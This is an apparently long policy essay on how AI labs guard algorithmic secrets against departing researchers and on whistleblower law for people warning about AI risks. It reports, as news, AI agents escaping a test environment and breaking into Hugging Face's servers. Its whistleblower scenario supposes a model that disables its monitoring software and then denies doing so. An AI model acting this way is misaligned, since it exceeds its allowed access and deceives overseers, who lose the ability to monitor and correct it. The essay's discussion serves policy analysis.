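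This makes algorithmic secrets harder to guard than model weights, the huge files of numbers that make up a trained model. A lab can keep weights on a few servers and watch for large transfers. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that an algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code.

DeepMind researchers published one such finding in March 2022. Developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. With the same amount of computation, a model a quarter of the size performed better when trained on more than four times as much text. Before the paper came out, a departing researcher could have told a rival the main point in one sentence.

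OpenAI kept a more famous method private for longer. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It said it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining how to train one. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap between the two releases at 4.3 months. The method had been secret for longer than that, since Reuters had reported on an early version of OpenAI's project in November 2023, fourteen months before DeepSeek's paper.

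### Why the old lab rarely finds out

Anyone who used o1-preview could see that the general idea worked, so rivals knew where to look. Other methods leave no trace visible to outsiders.

Suppose a researcher knows that training a model on its data in a certain order makes it better at mathematics. She moves to a rival lab and suggests this at a meeting in her second week. Her colleagues try it on a small model, find that it works, and add forty lines to the training code. Six months later the lab releases a model that is somewhat better at mathematics, but so are its competitors' new models. Her old lab can't see the new lab's code, and the model's answers don't reveal the order of its training data.

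Prepublication review would catch a researcher taking a method to a new lab only if the new lab wrote a paper about it, and the new lab has the same reasons as the old one to keep the method quiet.

A researcher may break a secrecy agreement without realizing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not recognize which parts of their knowledge are secret. The experts they consulted thought the risk from former employees was serious even when the adversary was an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to spend. Such an adversary needs no technical skill if a former employee is willing to talk.

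### How often researchers move, and how soon rivals catch up

Researchers at the leading labs change jobs often, and many go straight to a competitor. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, or 60 percent in total.

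In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's comparable figures were 3 for Meta in 2025, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. A high ratio partly reflects fast growth, so retention is a better measure of loyalty. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent.

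Some of the people who move are very senior. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his startup's team back, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Some researchers return to labs they have left. In January 2026 three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief, went back to OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. That summer Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the startup within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that she too was returning to OpenAI. Researchers who return can carry ideas between the labs where they have worked.

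AI methods improve quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. On that trend, a secret that halves the computing power needed is equivalent to about eight months of ordinary progress. The figures stop in 2023, so the current pace may differ.

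Rivals now match each other's results within months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. GPT-4 led Epoch's index of model capability for about a year. The Decoder reported that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, concluded that "nothing stays secret forever" after finding that open models have caught up twice as fast with each generation.

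These figures measure how soon rivals match a model's performance, which they can do without finding its method. They can use a different technique, more computing power, or distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Some of the methods behind GPT-4 may therefore still be secret. Labs also use new methods internally before they release anything, so a secret is already some months old when outsiders start measuring the lag.

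### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how job moves and rediscovery interact. The numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose one lab has a secret. Its rivals independently rediscover it at a rate of *r* times a year, and people who leave the lab carry it to a rival at a rate of *m* times a year. If both rates are steady, the expected wait until some rival has the secret is 1/(*r* + *m*) years. With *r* = 1 and *m* = 2, the expected wait is 4 months.

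A value of 2 for *m* is plausible for a secret that about thirty people know. If DeepMind keeps 78 percent of its new staff for two years, it loses about 12 percent a year. If 60 percent of those who leave join one of the three main rivals, about 7 percent of the people who know a secret take it to a rival each year, or about two people out of thirty.

Now suppose that every leaver has to wait a year before starting work at a rival. During the first year the secret can spread only through rediscovery. After that, the earliest leavers start their new jobs and it can spread both ways. The expected wait becomes

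(1 − e^(−*r*))/*r* + e^(−*r*)/(*r* + *m*)

years. The first part is the time the secret lasts, on average, within the first year. The second part adds the time it lasts afterwards, if it survives that long. With the same rates the total is about 9 months. A perfect lifelong ban on using the secret would remove *m* completely and leave 1/*r*, which is 12 months.

The next table repeats the calculation for a secret that rivals would take five years on average to rediscover, and adds some weaker controls.

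| Control | Expected wait if *r* = 1 | Expected wait if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 5 months |
| Lifelong ban that half of leavers obey | 6 months | 10 months |
| Six-month wait before joining a rival | 7 months | 11 months |
| One-year wait before joining a rival | 9 months | 15 months |
| Six people know the secret instead of thirty | 9 months | 20 months |
| Perfect lifelong ban | 12 months | 60 months |

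Lifelong control adds much only where rivals are slow to rediscover the secret. A perfect lifelong ban gains almost four years over a one-year wait when rediscovery is slow, but only three months when it is fast. OpenAI's reasoning method, which stayed secret for about fourteen months after the first press reports, looks like a case of fairly fast rediscovery. GCHQ's secret version of public-key cryptography, which outsiders rediscovered after four years, is closer to the slow case.

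To do better than a one-year wait, a lifelong ban on use would also have to stop about 84 percent of transfers by leavers if *r* is 1, and about 71 percent if *r* is 0.2. Leavers would probably break such a ban much more often than a waiting period, because a new job is much easier to detect than the use of a remembered idea. In the table, a ban that half of leavers obey does worse than a six-month wait.

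The calculation assumes that rediscovery happens at a steady rate, but a successful product can suddenly show every rival where to look. If AI systems do more of the research, rediscovery may speed up, which would shorten all the waits. The calculation also assumes that a departing researcher hands over a complete method that works at once. She may bring only a hint, and her new colleagues may need months to turn it into something useful.

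It also ignores theft and gossip. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and adds that there were probably other cases that never became public. No promise by a former employee would have prevented a break-in. If theft or careless conversation spreads a secret quickly enough, even perfect control over former employees would do little to slow it.

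Finally, the calculation measures how long it takes for any rival to get the secret, but not how much that delay is worth. A government may care only about labs in China, which probably hire far fewer people from American labs than American competitors do. A lab may not care whether a method stays secret for sixty months if a better one replaces it after eight. The controls may also slow the lab's own research, which could harm the lab more than the extra secrecy helps it.

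### The case for treating labs like weapons programs

People who want much tighter security are mostly worried about foreign spies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument in Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024. He complained that American labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of "key national defense projects". He thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, because better models would soon replace it. He was more worried about the methods labs were already developing, which he expected to lead to far more powerful systems. If China stole those methods, he argued, America would gain no advantage from its huge investments in AI.

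According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, this might require buildings like the sealed facilities where officials handle sensitive compartmented information, with thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers cut off from outside networks.

Later proposals deal more with people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of the most dangerous algorithmic secrets. It leaves open other questions, including how governments keep former spies from defecting and what such protection would cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests either giving security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs or borrowing only parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence services. The choice matters for people who later leave, because a clearance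 normally comes with lifelong agreements and a background check does not bind them after they go.

Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for a method that gives a large and lasting advantage. Such a method might exist, and a lab might not recognize its importance until the method had spread. But the speed at which labs have matched each other since 2024 suggests that most methods don't give such an advantage. A country that protected all of them like bomb designs would spend most of its effort on secrets that would last only months.

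Security researchers have been more cautious about what to recommend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which secrets deserve protection. They set out five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable adversary than the previous level, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the strongest states. They don't rank the measures within a level.

At the second level, a lab shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it and has a proper exit procedure. The third level adds formal compartments, each with its own NDA, and software that monitors staff for unusual behavior. The fourth level adds publication review and strict rules on foreign travel and on relationships that staff must report. The fifth level requires clearances or an equivalent, forbids remote work on the protected methods, and may include on-site housing.

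The study suggests only a few measures aimed at former employees: NDAs, screening when they leave, and clear warnings about the consequences of sharing. That may be because it covers only what labs can do alone. Still, it focuses mostly on limiting what people learn, which a lab can control much better than what they do five years after leaving.

The twenty experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that compartmentalizing information and watching for insider threats were important. They disagreed about whether the strongest measures were worth the damage to productivity and collaboration, though neither side denied the damage or the threat. The answer depends on how valuable the secrets are, which outsiders can't easily judge. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how to protect models from tampering, says that many security measures slow work so much that companies don't adopt them. It calls the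 protection of algorithmic secrets a "significantly underdeveloped" field.

### What critics expect to lose

Some critics think even strict controls would fail. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that NDAs and trade secret law may limit the disclosure of specific facts, but researchers who change jobs still spread their skills, methods and general insights. The argument is hard to dispute for ordinary contracts. It is less convincing against a rule that stops people from changing jobs at all, but such a rule would have greater drawbacks.

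Controls can drive away the people a lab most wants to keep. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind's losses coincided with its stricter rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some papers. DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Current and former staff also blamed aggressive offers from competitors, valuable shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's growing focus on products. The decline had begun before the Financial Times reported the new rules in 2025. The embargo may have contributed, but it is unclear how much.

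Better evidence comes from Michigan, which in 1985 repealed a law against non-competes, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that Michigan's inventors then became about 8 percent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in other states that didn't enforce non-competes. Later work by Marx and Fleming with Jasjit Singh found that enforcement also pushed inventors to move to states with looser rules, and that the most productive were especially likely to go. A country that restricted its AI researchers might similarly lose some of them to labs abroad, which would spread the know-how the restrictions were meant to contain.

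Strict controls would also protect the largest companies from new competitors, because many new AI companies begin when researchers leave old ones. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. If founders like these had promised never to use anything they had learned, their old employers could have challenged almost every technical decision they made. Investors would be slow to fund such a company. An established lab could afford lawyers, secure buildings and salaries for new hires waiting to start work.

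These objections apply most strongly to controls on researchers moving between American labs, and less strongly to a rule that restricted only work for hostile governments.

### Skill that nobody can write down

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for lifelong secrecy about a technical method. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined how much of the method was written down. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by practice and can't fully put into words. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and studied how the bomb had spread from country to country.

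The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb expected the practical side to be easy. Eugene Wigner told a friend that putting a bomb together would be simple once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Even the simpler bomb design, which fired one piece of uranium into another, needed a gun unlike any that the army or navy made.

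Other countries had to learn much of this again. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet scientists then took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, but they also had to develop the engineering skills themselves. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

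A second American laboratory also had trouble. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Livermore opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two test devices failed, one so badly that the tower it stood on was left standing. The designers had chosen new materials and techniques, so inexperience probably wasn't the only cause.

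Some evidence points the other way. According to Nautilus, three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from public information in a secret American experiment that ended in 1967. They didn't have to build it, though, and much of the difficulty at Los Alamos had come from turning a design into a working object. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that later programs benefit from knowing roughly how hard the task is, that people can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power, and that a crude bomb may need less skill. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but is unlikely to stop it.

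AI research also depends on experience. People who have trained large models develop a sense of which results to trust and which problems will go away on their own. But a frontier lab that hires from another is in a far better position than the Soviet Union was in 1945. It already has the chips, the software and many people who train large models. It can often test a borrowed idea on a small model within days, so a one-sentence description of the idea may be all it lacks.

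Tools can also replace skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Shared software has likewise replaced much of the skill needed for many steps in training AI models, and this probably happens faster with code than with plutonium.

The nuclear comparison works better for a company or country that is new to the frontier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is little use without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A newcomer might gain more from one experienced researcher than from many stolen documents, because the researcher could teach new colleagues and correct their mistakes.

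Controlling people is more useful than controlling documents where tacit skill matters most. But secrecy agreements usually don't cover a researcher's general skill, so only a restriction on where she works could keep that skill from a particular employer.

### Narrower controls

The simplest restriction of that kind would be a bar on work for named foreign states. Congress already imposes such a bar on people who have held the most sensitive intelligence posts. An AI version would let a researcher move from OpenAI to Anthropic but not to a company controlled by the Chinese government. Officials could enforce it fairly easily in many cases, because they would only have to establish who employed the researcher.

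Researchers have moved openly from American AI companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, joined ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Neither Chinese company belongs to the state, so a ban modeled on the intelligence law might not have applied to either man. Congress would have to decide whether the ban should also cover private companies in the countries it names.

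A wider bar could seriously hurt recruitment. Many researchers at American labs come from abroad, and a young Chinese scientist might turn down a job in San Francisco if it meant she could never work in China again. A permanent bar is also hard to justify when most of the secrets will be out of date within a few years. A limit of two or three years, for a small number of posts, would protect most of what a researcher knew and probably deter fewer people. It still wouldn't stop a secret from reaching a second American lab and leaking from there.

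Paid waiting periods would slow moves between all competitors, at home and abroad. In the calculation, a six-month wait adds about three months to the life of a quickly rediscovered secret, and a one-year wait adds about five. On the same rough staffing figures, a lab that made everyone wait a year before joining one of its three main rivals would pay about seven people to stay idle for every hundred it employed. The richest labs could afford that, but the world would lose a year of research from each person who waited. If the recent pace continued, the best AI model would be replaced about seven times during that year.

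For that reason, imposing the wait on everyone makes little sense. A lab could reserve it for people who know an important method that rivals seem unlikely to find soon, and end it early if the method became public. DeepMind already varies its terms by seniority. In California, where a lab can't enforce a non-compete, it could only offer to pay people who agreed to wait, and a rival that badly wanted someone could offer more.

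Small compartments protect a secret before anyone leaves the lab, because fewer people learn it. If six people know it instead of thirty, a fifth as many can take it to a rival. In the calculation, this works as well as a one-year wait when rivals rediscover secrets quickly, and better when they rediscover them slowly. Small compartments also limit what a hacker or a bribed employee can steal, and they need no new law.

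Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a hypothetical Dr. Chen, who works on training data and needs to know how different data mixtures affect a secret training recipe. In a lab with formal compartments, she never sees the recipe. A researcher with access writes her a summary of how its efficiency changes with the data, and the lab records the transfer. At the highest level of security, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and anyone moving between the two compartments must first complete a cooling-off period.

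This could slow research badly, because good ideas often come from people who see several parts of a problem at once. Engineers also have to know many of the methods they use, so a lab can't confine everything to six people. An AI coding assistant that can read all of a lab's code might also breach a compartment by revealing a secret method to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Compartments therefore suit a few exceptional secrets better than a lab's everyday research. They also have a legal advantage, since a list of who learned what, and when, would help a lab identify its secret in court.

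Review with binding deadlines would do the least to stop know-how from spreading through job moves, since it applies only to what people publish. It could still prevent accidental disclosures, such as a conference talk that reveals more than the speaker intended. Unlike a job move, publication gives a method to every competitor at once, including those that never hired anyone from the lab.

The hard part is deciding how long a lab may hold a paper. In the calculation, with no controls on leavers and *r* = 1, at least one rival would have the secret by the end of a six-month embargo in about 78 percent of cases. Even with *r* = 0.2, the figure is about 67 percent. Many long embargoes would therefore keep a method mainly from universities and smaller companies, while the lab's strongest competitors were already using it. If a lab had to answer within thirty days and give a specific reason and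 an end date for any longer delay, it would lose little secrecy on most papers. It might also keep some researchers who would otherwise leave to publish.

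## How would lifelong secrecy affect warnings about dangerous AI?

Secrecy rules meant to protect a lab's methods from rivals can also stop its researchers from warning the public. The researchers who test a frontier lab's newest model are usually the first to learn that it can help someone make a weapon or can evade its monitors. Outsiders may not know the model exists. The same researchers often know how the lab trained the model, so the lab has a genuine reason to restrict what they say. It can give that reason even when it mainly wants to avoid embarrassment.

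### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticize the company. Vox reported that the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

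OpenAI backed down within days. It said it would not take anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, although Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed it.

An ordinary NDA would have stopped Kokotajlo from describing an unpublished training method. The exit agreement would also have stopped him from calling OpenAI reckless, even though doing so reveals no method. The agreement was also easier to enforce than trade secret law because the company controlled the shares and did not have to prove harm first. Frank Snepp lost what he earned by breaking his promise to the CIA, while Kokotajlo stood to lose pay for work he had already done.

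In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the labs to drop non-disparagement clauses (promises not to criticize) for criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the labs to tolerate open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that labs not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

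OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were inside the company, so neither would help an employee who thought its leaders were the problem.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal that spring shows that warnings and secrecy do not always conflict, because he had been asking OpenAI to guard its secrets better. He had written a memo arguing that the company was poorly protected against foreign spies, and he shared it with the board after a security incident. By his account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo and later told him it was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

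### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Around October 1, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

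OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

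Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had used access that the company gave her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to the press and said the firings were making other staff afraid to speak.

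Twenty House Democrats add a possible explanation in a letter. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found self-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. In their letter, they also say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

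If both sides are being honest, they may disagree about who decides when a document no longer contains secrets. The intelligence agencies have a reviewer decide before publication, which causes delays. OpenAI seems to have decided after the document was shared, by dismissing the researchers. The public evidence doesn't show whether the researchers shared anything harmful, and the deleted messages would make it harder for either side to prove its case.

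The House letter also says that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The internal warning therefore reached people who could act on it, but they did not act in time.

### The clause at Google DeepMind

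In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that DeepMind staff were asking managers to free them from a promise much like OpenAI's old one. The disputed term is a non-disparagement clause that continues after people leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, though some reports called it an NDA. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google said that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left and that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety. It has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones.

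One employee thought that if Google could not enforce the clause, the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people". Whatever the intent, researchers will often keep quiet if they would have to pay a lawyer to find out whether they may speak.

British law would probably override part of the clause. An agreement cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include information that someone's health or safety is in danger. Telling the press can qualify if the matter is exceptionally serious and the worker acts reasonably and not for personal gain. But the law protects disclosures of information, not general criticism, so it might not help an employee who says only that DeepMind is moving too fast. It also excludes staff of the British intelligence services.

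### What American law protects

Most American whistleblower protection depends on the report going to an official or someone inside the company.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Press or public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade secret immunity | Any individual, including someone who has left | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | No |
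| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's AI transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues able to investigate | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected violation of law, including those transparency rules | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague able to investigate | No |
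| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, including Congress | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees; also contractors in a version proposed for the annual defense bill | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The government or the company | Apparently not |

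The trade secret immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act is the most useful of these to someone who has left. The Act's text, published by GovInfo, requires the disclosure to be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. Grimes reports in *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* that a court first granted it to a dismissed manager whose former employer accused her of passing trade secrets to her lawyer.

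The immunity applies only to claims under trade secret law. A lab could still try to sue for breach of contract, though a judge might refuse to enforce a contract that hid lawbreaking. The immunity also doesn't clearly cover a report of a serious but lawful danger.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills that gap. It bars AI developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the listed people. The risk must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. It must also take one of a few forms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from human control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that it is hard to calculate whether a new kind of danger meets this threshold.

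The definition of who is covered is also unclear, and could include most people who work on safety or security, or only a small team. The section's text, reproduced by FindLaw, does not mention former employees. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, even though labs often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

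If an employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, but the employee can also claim damages. These provisions would not clearly protect Korbak's conversations with METR, because the law does not list outside nonprofits among the recipients of protected reports.

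New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It matters to whistleblowers mainly because staff will be able to report breaches of these new duties under the state's general whistleblower law. That law already protects former employees and people who report dangers that break no rule, so a researcher at a New York office may be better protected than a colleague in San Francisco.

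The federal bill would extend similar protection nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the defense bill. As of August, neither had become law. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far, partly because it would stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

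The lack of protection for public warnings matters because these warnings can achieve what confidential reports may not. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites anonymous sources who said that a bipartisan Senate safety bill was largely motivated by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI would escape control. California's attorney general, by contrast, has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

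### The intelligence agencies' channels

Intelligence staff can take secrets to an inspector general, who investigates the agency from within but is meant to be independent of its managers. A 1998 law lets an employee or contractor report an "urgent concern", which can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity. The inspector general has fourteen days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee can go to the committees herself, but she must first tell the agency's head and follow instructions on protecting the secrets.

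Unlike SB 53, this gives her an official with the clearance to hear everything and direct access to the agency's records. But the agency can obstruct the process. In August 2019, an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not qualify. The committees received the complaint weeks later, after the dispute had become public. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

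In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported another delay, in which a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had not reached Congress after about eight months. Officials then showed it to senior members of Congress. Gabbard denied wrongdoing, and the inspector general's office had not found the allegation against her credible, so the law's deadline may not have applied.

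Later laws forbid agencies from punishing staff for using these channels, including by revoking their clearances. Employees have rarely won such cases. In 2018 the Daily Beast described an inspector general's unfinished review of 190 retaliation complaints at six intelligence agencies. Investigators had ruled for the employee in one of them. Some of the other complaints were presumably weak, but a success rate that low suggests staff can't rely on these protections.

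A former employee is in an even weaker position. She can complain to an inspector general, who may accept complaints from anyone, but the 1998 law opens its route to Congress only to employees. She has no access to records that would support her complaint. The rules against retaliation mostly protect jobs and security clearances, which she may no longer have.

Retired officials have little protection when they report problems. In 2002 three NSA retirees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, and a former congressional aide, Diane Roark, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the NSA was wasting money on a surveillance program called Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the NSA, helped the investigators, whose report largely supported the complaint. In 2007 FBI agents searching for the source of a newspaper leak raided the homes of all four complainants and later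 Drake's. Prosecutors charged only Drake, who had also spoken to a reporter, and their case mostly collapsed.

### A hidden test result under both systems

Suppose a researcher on the safety team of a large California lab finds that the lab's newest model, while writing code for staff, switched off the software monitoring it in three of 200 sessions and then denied doing so. In its published safety report, the lab says its staff saw no attempts to evade monitoring. The researcher objects, resigns, returns her laptop and joins a competitor.

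Her best argument is that the report was false. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. She can hire a lawyer and tell the attorney general in confidence what she saw, including how the monitoring worked. The trade secret immunity would protect her from liability under trade secret law for what she tells either of them.

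If the lab had published nothing about monitoring, her position would be weaker. She would have to argue that the lab had failed to report a critical safety incident. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count as such an incident if it materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. If the three sessions had been part of such a test, she might have no violation to report. She could then be safer reporting a minor false statement by the lab than a serious danger the lab had never mentioned.

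She would also have to rely mainly on memory. Copying the session logs on her last day could expose her to a lawsuit like the one xAI brought against Xuechen Li. The attorney general could try to obtain the logs, but only if her account persuaded his office to investigate. If she went to a newspaper, SB 53 would not protect her, and the lab could sue her for breach of contract. The lab might hesitate to sue, because a lawsuit would publicize the result. Her new employer might also be uneasy, which could keep her silent, much as former officials stay silent to protect their next job.

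Now suppose the model belongs to an intelligence agency and the test is classified. She can't describe the result to a lawyer who lacks the right clearance. She could tell an inspector general everything, and the inspector general could read the logs the same day. A current employee's complaint could reach Congress in three weeks, but as a former employee, she can only hope the inspector general pursues hers. If she writes an article, she must submit it for review before publishing it. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but if they refused to clear the article, she would have to challenge the refusal in court. She could go to prison for telling a reporter about the result.

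Applying the government's controls to the lab would combine the weaknesses of both systems. If the federal government classified the lab's test results, a researcher could no longer describe them to California's attorney general unless his staff had clearances, and the trade secret immunity would not protect her for disclosing classified information. If the lab itself required prepublication review for life, it would read every former researcher's criticism before the public did. SB 53 would probably stop the lab from reviewing a covered employee's report to the state, but it would not stop the lab from reviewing an article she wrote for a newspaper.

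### The case for secrecy, and ways to separate a warning from a method

Labs have good reasons not to let every employee decide what to publish. A convincing warning that a model can help make a pathogen may need to include examples of the model's answers, which could help someone make the pathogen. A detailed account of how a model escaped its monitors could help people defeat monitoring elsewhere. A researcher may also see an alarming result without knowing that colleagues have already fixed the cause.

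A lab cannot easily tell a conscientious leak from a hostile one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that the firings followed the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging a conference room. A security team that had just found a listening device would naturally worry about self-deleting messages.

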